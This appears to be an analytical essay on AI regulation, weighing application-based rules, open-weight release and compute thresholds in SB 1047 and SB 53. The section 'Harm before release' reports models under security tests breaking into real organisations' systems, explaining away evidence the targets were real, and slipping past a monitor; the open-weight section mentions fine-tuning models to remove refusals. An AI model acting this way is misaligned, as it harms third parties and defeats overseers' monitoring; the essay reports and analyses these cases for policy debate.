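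The law therefore does attach duties to general-purpose things above a set quantity, before anyone has misused them, so Ng's principle fails as a general rule about how law works. This gives compute thresholds only limited support, because chemists can calculate how far a given quantity of ammonia would spread and how many people it could poison, but nobody can calculate the equivalent harm from a model trained with 10^26 operations.

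### Whether a general-purpose model has an application to inspect

Ng's approach works best when a product has a specific purpose. If a company sells a tool for finding tumours in scans, the FDA can ask which tumours it detects, in which patients, and how often it is wrong. The answers depend on much more than the underlying model.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. It divides a technology's progress into invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, illustrates these stages with a new language model (invention), a legal research tool built on it (innovation) and the work of persuading law firms to adopt the tool (diffusion). In slides on the same work, Narayanan describes a "big gap between models and products" and notes that testing a model doesn't show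 whether a product is useful.

The gap is much smaller for a general assistant such as ChatGPT, because the product's purpose is hardly more specific than the model's. Jérémie Harris, a co-founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that such a system has too many uses to count, including health care, space exploration and software engineering. He said that regulating them one at a time would be a losing game of whack-a-mole, and that some risks come from the model itself.

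Ng counts a chat system as an application and gives misinformation as its typical risk. But no single regulator covers a system that also drafts contracts, writes code and discusses symptoms. Whether the FDA can regulate a product as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for, so an assistant that nobody markets for medicine can answer many medical questions without counting as a device.

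Regulators could each oversee their own field, and laws against fraud and discrimination apply whatever tool the offender used. This is probably good enough for most everyday harms. It is less promising for flaws that every product built on a model inherits. In a letter on SB 1047, Ng points out that people can trick even well-trained commercial models into giving harmful answers. A firm that rents a model to build a legal research tool usually can't fix that flaw.

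His remark that nobody can judge a blender's safety from its motor also holds only when the motor is sound, because a motor that catches fire makes any blender unsafe. In the Takata recalls, one supplier's defective air-bag inflators made tens of millions of vehicles of many brands unsafe. Aviation regulators certify the design of an aircraft engine separately from the aircraft, and their tests include whether the casing can contain a broken fan blade.

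There may also be no separate application maker to regulate. If a criminal asks a general assistant for help with a cyberattack, the only company involved is the one that trained the model and runs it. That company would have to follow the rule even if the law called the assistant an application.

### Newsom's veto

Ng considered Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 a win for his side. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024), he repeated that the bill's fundamental mistake was regulating technology instead of applications, and praised the governor's call for evidence-based regulation.

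Part of the veto message does resemble Ng's argument. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill ignored whether a system is used in a high-risk setting, helps make critical decisions or handles sensitive data. He wrote that the bill would have applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as the large ones or more so, and that a law covering only the largest could give the public a false sense of security. Unlike Ng's example of the small motor, which supports leaving models unregulated, this warning suggests that the bill covered too few of them.

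Newsom also agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He called for safety protocols and "proactive guardrails", and openly disagreed with people who said there was no problem to solve. He never proposed limiting the law to applications. He contrasted a threshold based on cost and computing with an assessment of a system's actual risks, which could just as well mean testing the model.

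Regulating AI by its application suits a model that decides who gets a loan, but it could miss the events SB 1047 was aimed at, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. Someone could begin planning such an attack in an ordinary chat window that no regulator would classify as high-risk.

Some readers doubted that Newsom meant what he wrote. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, did not believe at all that the governor found the bill too narrow, and noted the heavy lobbying against it. Newsom's later conduct is better evidence of his views. A year after the veto he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and also applies regardless of where a model will be deployed. Evidently he could accept a compute threshold when it triggered lighter duties.

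### Harm before release

On Ng's definition, a model that engineers are still testing in a data centre is technology and not yet an application. The case for governing only applications therefore depends on models doing little harm at that stage, and events in 2026 put that in doubt.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Nine days later, on 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that three Claude models had similarly entered the real systems of three organisations. Each was taking a common type of security test, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the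 tests had left them with it.

One model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the company as real. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by then had not noticed anything.

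Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Neither that early version nor the internal research model was a product with customers. Anthropic regularly runs tests of this kind before releasing a model because, in its words, "we don't yet know what it is capable of".

In July, Anthropic saw the incidents mainly as an operational failure. After investigating further, it concluded in September that the models had also behaved badly, by explaining away evidence that the targets were real and by pursuing the task recklessly. Its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model more readily acknowledged that it might do harm, but it stopped the attack only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs,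 and two newer models did so in roughly 30%.

A motor on a test bench can throw off a part and injure a bystander, but it doesn't search thousands of addresses for something to break into. Ng's argument also assumes that turning the technology into an application takes substantial work, in which engineers design a product that a regulator can examine. In these tests, that work consisted only of providing some software tools and written instructions.

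A defender of Ng's view could say that the test was itself a use. People had told the models to break into computers, and the law could punish careless testing, or require secure test environments, without counting any operations. This is a good reply, but anyone who makes it can no longer claim that a model in the data centre is only a piece of math. It is harder to blame everything on the faulty connection, because Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

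All these models ran without the cyberattack filters on Anthropic's public products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. In this respect the models were more dangerous before release than after, so a law that applied only from the application stage would come too late to address that danger.

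The incidents give less support to compute thresholds in particular. The damage was far below what SB 53 defines as catastrophic, and the law probably did not require Anthropic to report the incidents, because the law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that such behaviour starts at 10^26 operations.

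In an estimate he gave the Senate, Ng put the chance that a leading AI system goes rogue at less than 1 in 1,000, the chance that other leading systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it at less than 1 in 100, and the chance that it gains the means to wipe out humanity at less than 1 in 100. Multiplied together, these give 1 in 10 million over a century. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable. Multiplying the figures is valid only if each one is the chance of that step given that the earlier steps have happened, and a system that has gone rogue may be good at misleading the others.

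Anthropic saw a small example of this when it checked whether its monitoring would have caught Mythos 5. One monitor, which used another Claude model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Other monitors did better, and the result comes from a single incident, so it can't replace Ng's figure of 1 in 100, but it suggests that his figure is optimistic.

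### How application-first advocates answer

Ng had already softened his position a little before Anthropic's disclosures. On 2 June 2026, the Trump administration issued a light executive order on AI and cybersecurity after considering a licensing regime for the most powerful models, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Ng discussed the order that week in *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, a letter in his newsletter, The Batch. He wrote that Anthropic's Mythos was a significant advance in finding software flaws, and that attackers might exploit such flaws before defenders could fix them. He called this a legitimate risk and found it reasonable for companies to share frontier models with the government voluntarily.

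The risk he acknowledged there comes from what a model can do, and the measure he approved applies to models, not to products built on them. Because the scheme is voluntary, he could support it and still oppose legal duties. He warned that a real danger makes over-regulation more tempting, and compared the result to the rules in many American states that require hundreds of hours of training to braid hair for a living. He thought no regulation would be better than that.

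Ng has not changed his mind about the largest risks. In September he told Bloomberg TV that warnings of human extinction were "much more science fiction than science", and that the industry spreads them for publicity and to shape regulation, according to Constantin's *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (2026). Constantin notes that the preamble to the EU's AI Act lists loss of human control beside the more familiar risks that Ng takes seriously. This shows what European legislators were worried about, but it doesn't prove him wrong. In October, The Batch's *Halloween 2026* (2026) reported that agents under test at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had acted beyond their developers' intent. Ng's introduction to the issue acknowledged "real problems to solve" but again complained of fear-mongering.

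Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Regulate the products* that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, took the application side at a meeting on AI hosted by King Charles in September, saying that lawmakers should regulate products. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use for large training runs, so it would gain from rules that do not cover training.

Narayanan and Kapoor now argue on different grounds. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They conclude that society needs defences beyond making models safe and keeping them out of the wrong hands, and they call resilience the most neglected of these. They do not claim that models are harmless until someone builds a product. If they are right about availability, duties on a few large developers cannot be enough. Such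 duties may still help, and the three want a broad range of defences, including work on the models themselves.

Kapoor had been more specific a year earlier in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), an article with several co-authors that supports transparency from developers, independent audits and preventing AI systems from improving themselves unmonitored. Each of these measures applies to the company that builds the model, whatever its customers later do with it.

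In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, the data scientist Ben Lorica (2026) openly combines the two approaches. He thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely and would by default use existing law to govern applications, sector by sector. But after the year's incidents, he also supports security requirements for training, reports of serious incidents involving internal models, and access for independent testers to unreleased models. For rules like these, lawmakers have to decide which companies are covered while a model is still in training, when it has no users to count and no sector whose regulator could take charge. They would need another test, such as the developer's size, the model's abilities or the amount of computing.

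## Research, release and open-weight models

Ng wants the law to apply once engineers turn a model into an application. Among other critics of SB 1047, Yann LeCun would keep the law out of research and development, Jeremy Howard would apply it to people who run a model but not to people who publish one, and Anjney Midha, a partner at a16z, would apply it to people who misuse models. All of them were defending open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. For these models, the choice of rule determines who, if anyone, must take precautions before a crime happens.

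### LeCun on research and development

LeCun told the Financial Times in October 2023 that "regulating research and development in AI is incredibly counterproductive", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*. He accused the companies asking for rules of wanting "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established firms from competitors. According to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, he found it "incredibly arrogant" of them to think only they could develop AI safely.

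He had explained his reasoning to senators a month earlier, calling the AI systems released so far "basic infrastructure" that is not very useful until someone customises it for a particular purpose (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2024). On this view, a model is like the open-source software that runs the internet, and the law can deal with the products companies build on it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who testified beside him, agreed about internet protocols but was less convinced about powerful models. He pointed out that OpenAI kept its model on its own computers and sold access to it, which let the company set rules for how customers used the model.

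LeCun's written statement was milder than his newspaper interview. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he accepted that not every model "can or should be open sourced" and welcomed work with regulators on transparency requirements and red-teaming standards. Developers do much of their red-teaming before release, so such standards would affect development. LeCun was speaking for Meta and praising voluntary commitments, so perhaps he objects only to binding rules on research.

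SB 1047 would have been binding. In June 2024 he asked whether it would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry", a remark quoted in The Nation (2024). That September, according to VentureBeat, he wrote that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do.

He kept to this view after the incidents of 2026, in which models under test broke into real companies' systems. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quotes him as saying that the agents did what people had asked, that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed", and that the incidents were "totally preventable". If he is right, the obvious remedy is a rule requiring secure sandboxes, but such a rule would regulate research and development.

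### Howard on weights and deployment

Howard, a co-founder of the research company Answer.AI, helped to develop the method of training a general language model and then fine-tuning it. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) distinguishes release from deployment, two terms that SB 1047 mentioned without defining. Release means making a model's weights and code available to others, free or for a fee. Deployment means running a system that uses them, such as ChatGPT, for customers or only inside the company.

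His technical argument begins with the weights, which are a list of numbers. For Llama 3 70B, a Meta model that was among the strongest open-weight models of the time, the list has about 70 billion numbers, starting with 0.0005, 0.0005 and 0.0004. The file does nothing without a program to use it, and Llama 3's program is under 300 lines long. The program turns each token of the user's text into another list of numbers, multiplies that list by the weights and adds up the results. It repeats the multiplying and adding many times, with small adjustments in between, such as replacing negative numbers with zero.

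The output is another list of numbers, which other software can turn into the next word. It can affect the world only if someone connects it to something, such as a chat window or a tool that carries out commands. Howard concludes that creating weights, publishing them and even running the calculation are harmless in themselves, though he grants that people can use a model to do harm. He therefore saw no reason for SB 1047 to require that developers have a way to shut a model down before they start training it. Howard counts connecting a model to outside systems during training as deployment, and would regulate it.

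This makes Howard's rule more robust than LeCun's. The models that broke into companies in 2026 had tools and internet access, so by Howard's definition their developers had already deployed them, and a law like his could have applied.

Howard also argues that nobody can guarantee the safety of published weights. A company can build safeguards such as request filters into a system, but anyone who downloads a model can retrain it. He gives the example of Qwen 2 72B, a Chinese model that described Taiwan as "an inseparable part of China". A version called Dolphin, fine-tuned for about 0.03% of the original training time, described Taiwan as a sovereign state with a complex political status. Howard reasons that if developers must show that a model will stay safe whatever others do to it, they can never publish it, and the best models will belong to companies that only sell access.

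Howard proposed fixing the bill by making it cover "AI systems" instead of "AI models". He later added a note saying that, according to a committee of the California legislature, the original definition was already meant to cover systems. Although he insists that weights are only numbers, he would have kept the compute threshold and applied it to the total computing used to build all the models in a system, including fine-tuning.

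### Midha on misuse

In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) said on his firm's podcast that "there should be zero liability at the model layer." He wants the law to target malicious users and certain high-risk applications instead. He sees models as neutral tools, like databases, which may make familiar attacks such as phishing faster and larger. He thinks the catastrophes that worried the bill's supporters are mostly science fiction, and would rather the government invested in defences that use AI.

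Midha compares liability for a model that others have fine-tuned to holding carmakers liable for every accident by a driver who has modified the car. That would be unfair, but American courts do hold carmakers liable for defective designs, and federal law requires new cars to meet safety standards before sale, so the comparison does not support zero liability. People harmed by a model can already sue its developer for negligence, although they may not win. Taken literally, Midha's rule would give AI developers protection that carmakers lack.

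### The same crime under each rule

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. A small firm spends $50,000 fine-tuning the model to stop it refusing requests about hacking, then sells access to security testers. One customer uses it to shut down a city's water supply, causing $600 million in damage. The table shows what each rule would require. LeCun has described his position mostly in general terms, so his column is an interpretation.

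| Step | LeCun | Howard | Midha | SB 1047 (final text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory trains the model | No rules | No rules, unless it connects the model to outside systems | No liability | Safety plan, security and shutdown capability |
| The laboratory publishes the weights | No rules | No rules | No liability | Release allowed only if the risk of critical harm is not unreasonable |
| The firm fine-tunes the model | No rules | No rules until someone runs it in a system | No liability | No duties for the firm; the laboratory's duty of care covers the new version |
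| The firm sells access | Rules for products | Rules for systems above the threshold | Rules only if the application is high-risk | No duties under the bill |
| The customer attacks the water supply | Criminal law | Criminal law | Criminal law | Criminal law |

Everyone would prosecute the customer. Under Howard's rule, the small firm would also have to test its system, because the laboratory's 2 × 10^26 operations count towards the total. This is partly reasonable, since the firm removed the refusals and can monitor its customers. But a firm with $50,000 to spend is poorly equipped to test a model for dangerous abilities, and the laboratory, which spent far more, would have no obligations under the rule. Open-source advocates usually want to spare small firms such burdens.

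If no firm is involved and the attacker downloads the weights and fine-tunes them on rented chips, the rules of LeCun, Howard and Midha place a legal duty before the attack only on the attacker. Only SB 1047 would have required anyone else to take precautions. Binding only the attacker may be good enough for an ordinary fraud, where police can often find the culprit and a court can order repayment. It works much less well for $600 million in damage, which almost no attacker could repay, and even less well if the attacker lives in a country that will not extradite them.

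### Published weights cannot be recalled

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, argues for precautions before release in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024). The office of Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, helped to arrange the article. Bengio calls himself a lifelong supporter of open source but denies that it is "an end in itself". He cites an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child sexual abuse material. The developer's terms forbade this, but "now the model is released and we can never go back". He wants a democratic process to weigh the risks and benefits of opening much more capable models, so that the most reckless company does not make the choice for everyone.

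Bengio can accept Howard's whole argument that weights are inert and still hold that publication matters, because it is the last moment at which one company controls every copy. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made this point to the Senate in July 2023. According to 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said that a company running its own model can monitor its use, cut off a user or change what the model will do. *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that once the weights are out, "It's entirely out of your hands".

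American laboratories must register with the government before possessing anthrax, even though anthrax stored in a freezer doesn't infect anyone. The comparison supports Bengio's argument only if a model could be comparably dangerous, and finding that out requires testing the model.

Bengio's example gives little support to a compute threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest well-known open-weight model of August 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations by the usual rule of thumb. Image generators took far less computing to train, so SB 1047 would not have covered the model he described. The bill's definition of critical harm also did not include that kind of abuse.

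Nobody can withdraw published weights, which is also much of their appeal. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whose criticism of the bill Bengio was answering, warned that developers would not build on models that someone could shut down. A start-up using downloaded weights does not have to worry about this. Howard adds that outside researchers need the weights to study a model properly and make it safer. These are good reasons to publish most models, and Bengio's worry concerns the few whose dangers might outweigh them.

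LeCun thinks such worries are inflated. In a June 2026 speech at the United Nations, he compared limiting access to AI for security reasons to limiting the printing press in the 15th century (transcribed in Belshaw 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). In a November post that Faisal quotes, he accused Amodei of "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" and said Amodei had done so since GPT-2.

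OpenAI, where Amodei then worked, announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019. It at first published only a smaller version, for fear that people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive text. 观察者网 reports that Cornell researchers later tested how credible the models' output was. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and a version half its size, which OpenAI had published in August 2019, scored 6.72. By then, holding back the full model was achieving very little, which counts against OpenAI's forecast. But OpenAI could correct its excess of caution by publishing the full model, as it did in November 2019, whereas it could not have taken back a dangerous model after publishing it.

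In July 2026, dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), says open-source software supports most of the internet. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, did not sign, and replied on the company's website that it does not want a ban but wants mandatory safety testing of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed".

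Howard's argument about safeguards still counts against this proposal. If a closed model fails a test, its developer can add filters and still sell access, but the developer of an open-weight model may have to keep it private because users can remove the filters. A test with the same pass mark for both could therefore stop far more open releases than closed ones. Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, fear that lawmakers could ban open-source AI inadvertently, and such a test is one way this could happen. Bengio would presumably accept blocking the open release of a model that really could help cause a catastrophe.

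### What the SB 1047 amendments changed

Wiener tried to address the open-source objections while the bill was in the legislature. In June 2024 he announced that developers would not be liable for a version of their model that someone else had fine-tuned with more than 25% of the computing used to train the original. Howard replied that fine-tuning Dolphin had taken only 0.03%.

The final bill set a fixed minimum of $10 million. A firm that fine-tuned someone else's model would have become the developer of a new model, with its own duties, only if it spent more than that and also passed the compute threshold for fine-tuning. This reassured small firms that adapting a model would not bring them under the law, but it helped the laboratory that published the original much less. For a model that cost $100 million to train, a modification on Dolphin's scale would cost about $30,000, far below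 the minimum, so the laboratory's duty of care would still have covered the cheap modifications that Howard described. The European Commission's guidelines, which face the same problem, draw the line at about one third of the original model's training compute.

The amendments dealt better with the shutdown duty, which in the final text applied only to models "controlled by the developer". Bengio says this exception was meant to let open-source developers comply. Developers did not have to be able to switch off copies on other people's computers. Li's warning then applied mainly to firms that rent access to a model and so already depend on its owner.

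Other changes concerned liability. Midha had complained that developers would have to prove a model could not possibly cause harm, and that they might go to jail for misrepresenting its capabilities. The early draft required "reasonable assurance", which is less than proof. According to Kohler, the final bill required "reasonable care" and no longer included criminal penalties for perjury. Li had also written that the bill would hold the original developer liable when someone misused a model, but the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed this reading in an open letter to her. Under the final version, fraud committed with a model would not have been enough to make its developer liable, because the duty of care covered only critical harms. Brookings (2024) observed that possible misrepresentations of the bill had influenced even its last amendment.

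The final bill still posed a serious problem for open-weight developers because it required reasonable protections against "unsafe post-training modifications", and nobody had a reliable way to stop people from retraining weights they had downloaded. A cautious lawyer might have advised a laboratory not to publish a model above the threshold.

### Objections to the threshold and objections to the duties

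These objections to SB 1047 concern the duties it imposed, not its compute threshold. If the bill had instead covered models that failed a test for dangerous abilities, whatever their training compute, LeCun could still have complained that it regulated research. Howard could still have said that nobody can guarantee the safety of published weights, and Midha would still have opposed liability for developers.

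A law can keep the trigger of 10^26 operations but impose lighter duties. California did roughly this with SB 53, which mainly requires reports and safety frameworks and creates no liability for harm that users cause. Howard's argument that open-source developers could never comply does not apply to such a law, because a laboratory can describe a model without guaranteeing what others will do with it. LeCun could still object to the law, but he would have less reason to predict that it would end an industry.

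Many critics combined the two kinds of objection. LeCun was one of more than 200 people who signed the September 2024 open letter *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, which warns that the bill would stifle open-source development and does not mention the threshold. In messages attached to the letter, one signatory wrote that AI is at its core "math and statistics", while the Stanford researcher Surya Ganguli asked the governor to "regulate use cases" and not make people afraid to release open models. Ganguli feared the consequences for people covered by the bill, and a different test for coverage would not have removed that fear.

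Midha objected to the threshold itself. He argued that as training methods improve, models will need far fewer than 10^26 operations to match abilities that once took that many, so the threshold would soon cover many more models. Such improvement is plausible, but it would have the opposite effect, because capable models could stay below a fixed threshold and the law would miss them. Cheaper computing would bring more models over the threshold, but the bill's $100 million cost condition would have excluded many of those.

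Midha thought the cost condition was no better, because nobody had settled whether it included salaries, data or earlier training runs. The final version of the bill counted only the price of computing, not salaries or data. He also compared training operations to the steel used to make a car, which indicates little about what the car can do. The amount of steel is still a fair guide to a car's weight, even if it is a poor guide to its brakes. Whether the number of operations is a fair guide to the abilities that worry lawmakers is a separate question from who should be liable for a crime.

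## Does a compute threshold regulate computation or the activity of large-scale training?

The "regulating math" objection is right that, under the laws now in force, the amount of arithmetic a developer does in training helps determine its legal duties. Its conclusion that the law controls the arithmetic doesn't follow, because a law can depend on a number without controlling it. For example, American building codes generally require a second exit from a room meant for 50 or more people. An owner who adds the door may then use the room for that many people. A speed limit does control the number it depends on, because drivers can comply only by keeping their speed down.

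The same test works for AI laws. A rule controls computation, as a speed limit controls speed, if the people it covers must compute less to comply. If they can comply by doing something else, such as publishing a report, the threshold only determines whom the rule covers.

### The parts of SB 53

A rule with a compute threshold binds certain people, has a trigger that brings them under it, gives them duties, and aims to prevent some harm. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the count of operations is part of the trigger. The act binds a "frontier developer", in practice a company, that has trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. The harm it aims to prevent is a catastrophe that kills or injures dozens of people or destroys property on a huge scale.

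The act requires developers to publish information, report to the state and tell the truth. A large developer must publish a safety framework and model reports. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models, normally every three months. No frontier developer may retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger, and a large one must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns. Once the act covers a company, it cannot fulfil any of these duties by doing less computation.

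The act's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers. A start-up with $100 million in revenue that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have to publish the short model report, but the attorney general could not seek those penalties if it didn't. This looks like a gap in the law, and it would be a strange one if the law were meant to police computation.

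A critic can answer that a trigger affects behaviour whatever its drafters intended. From 1696 England taxed houses by their number of windows, as a rough measure of the owner's wealth, and owners bricked up windows to pay less. A company planning a training run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations might likewise reduce it to stay below the threshold.

A compute threshold works more like a limit when it triggers heavier duties, because companies have more reason to stay below it. SB 53 requires staff time and perhaps causes a company some embarrassment, a small burden compared with the roughly $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for the computing in a run of 10^26 operations. A company competing to build the best model also can't stay under a fixed threshold for long without falling behind. SB 1047 would have given companies a stronger reason to stay below its threshold, because it would have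 barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

### Heim and Koessler's case for counting operations

Lawmakers could have chosen another trigger, such as a model's test scores or its number of users. Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, compare the options and conclude that training compute is the best available starting point. Only one of their six reasons concerns danger.

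That reason is a chain of correlations. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts data. Lower loss tends to bring greater abilities, which tend to bring greater risks because a malicious user can do more with the model and more people rely on it. Each link has exceptions, so Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They also say this is the most important of their six reasons and perhaps the most controversial. How many dangerous models the filter misses is an empirical question, separate from the question of what the threshold regulates.

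The other reasons are practical:

- **It is easy to measure.** A developer can calculate a single figure from the model's design or from records of the hardware. Tests of ability are numerous and disputed, and they date quickly.
- **It is hard to evade.** A developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. A developer can make a model score badly on a test without making it any weaker.
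- **Developers know it before training.** Test results require a model to test, and user numbers require a release. An early estimate lets the law require protection against theft while the run is still going on.
- **Outsiders can check it.** A company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, without seeing the training data or the model's design.
- **It rises with cost.** Heim and Koessler put the computing for a run of 10^25 operations at about $7 million, a tenth of their figure for 10^26. A high threshold therefore spares most start-ups and universities.

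The advantage of being hard to evade is less durable than some of the others, because it assumes that methods stay the same. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can have the same effect as using 5 to 20 times as much training compute. They regard better methods as ordinary progress, which is fair, but the law still doesn't cover a model that stays below the threshold because its developer found a better method.

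The link between compute and cost also weakens over time. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years for AI chips. At that rate, a run that cost $70 million would cost $7 million after seven years, and many more companies could afford it. SB 53's revenue test would still exempt them from the heavier duties.

### What the count should not decide

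Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to serve only as an "initial filter". A threshold should identify the models that deserve attention, so that governments learn what companies are building and companies put enough effort into understanding the risks. Tests and risk assessments should then determine which safety measures a model needs. Heim and Koessler compare this with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before it studies the ecological risk more fully.

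Their general principle is that a cruder measure should trigger duties that are lighter and easier to lift. They allow some precautions based on compute alone, such as protecting the weights against theft, provided the developer can drop them if the model turns out to be safe. They also make an exception for thresholds so high that only a few rich companies are affected. For example, they would let a threshold decide which large cloud providers must check their customers' identities.

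SB 53 mostly follows this advice. A large developer that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model must have a procedure for checking for dangers, and what the company does next depends on what it finds. If lawmakers objected to the computation itself, a reassuring test result would not change what the company had to do.

The fit is weaker for SB 53 and SB 1047. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider can avoid the heavier duties by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk, an option Heim and Koessler approve of. SB 53 has no such exemption, so a developer whose model is above the threshold must publish its reports even if the model is demonstrably harmless. SB 1047 went further by requiring a shutdown capability before anyone had tested the model, based on compute and cost alone. Heim and Koessler might have accepted this as a precaution, but the bill did not let a developer drop the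 capability simply because the tests went well.

### Cases on both sides of the line

SB 53's definitions classify some activities differently even though they involve the same amount of arithmetic. In the table's examples, each developer carries out the run as planned.

| Case | Operations | Does SB 53 apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory simulates the weather by solving physical equations | 1.2 × 10^26 | No | It trains no model |
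| A laboratory trains an AI model that only forecasts the weather | 1.2 × 10^26 | No | The model is not designed for general output |
| A company trains a language model | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | It is a general-purpose model above the line |
| A company trains a hundred separate language models | 1.2 × 10^24 each | No | The count applies to each model |
| A company trains one language model in a hundred successive stages | 1.2 × 10^24 each | Yes | The stages add up |
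| A company trains a language model just under the line | 0.99 × 10^26 | No | The act requires more than 10^26 |
| A hobbyist runs a fast home computer for a year | About 3 × 10^21 | No | The total is some 30,000 times too small |

The AI weather forecaster tests the slogan better than the physical simulation does, because training it could involve the same kinds of multiplication as training the language model, on the same chips and for just as long. Of the two AI models, SB 53 covers only the language model, because of the breadth of its training data and what its developer designed it to do. Using 10^26 operations is therefore not enough to bring anyone under the act. It is not strictly necessary either, since a developer that has begun training and intends to use that many can also be covered.

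The interim definition in Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) covered "any model" trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the order's reporting duty arguably extended to a weather-forecasting model of that size. The order set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Its drafters evidently thought that a much smaller model could be dangerous if it had learned about biology. If they had been worried about operations as such, they would have had no reason to treat these models differently.

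The hundred separate models take as much arithmetic in total as the single large one. The law treats them differently because a hundred small models don't add up to one with the large model's abilities, which also makes splitting a run an unattractive way to avoid the law. The boundary between training one model and training several is not perfectly clear, though. Developers often train many small models to find a good method before the main run. The act counts "the original training run" and later modifications, which suggests that these experiments don't count. The act does not address a developer who trains several models separately and then merges their weights.

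Critics have a fairer complaint about training runs just under the threshold. A model trained with 0.99 × 10^26 operations is surely about as dangerous as one trained with 1.01 × 10^26, which is only 2% more. Heim and Koessler report that the industry's training compute grows fourfold each year, and at that rate 2% is about five days of growth. Every numerical limit, including a voting age, treats nearly identical cases differently. People tolerate this when the line has to go somewhere and the consequences of being on the wrong side are modest. The developer of the smaller model may not stay outside the act for long, since another 2 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning on that model would put it over the threshold. The model would already be far above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

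A hobbyist's home computer that performs 100 trillion operations a second would need more than 30,000 years to reach 10^26 operations. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $5,000 of rented computing buys about 7 × 10^21 operations, or one part in 14,000 of that total. If computing kept getting cheaper at the rate they cite, $5,000 would buy 10^26 operations after about 29 years. That is too long to rely on a trend, but the calculation shows why a fixed threshold needs updating to keep exempting small developers.

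### Clusters and cloud accounts

The reporting requirement for computing clusters in Executive Order 14110 is a better example for critics than SB 53. Companies, individuals and other organisations that "acquire, develop, or possess" a large enough cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power. A cluster qualified if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected at more than 100 gigabits a second, and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second for training AI.

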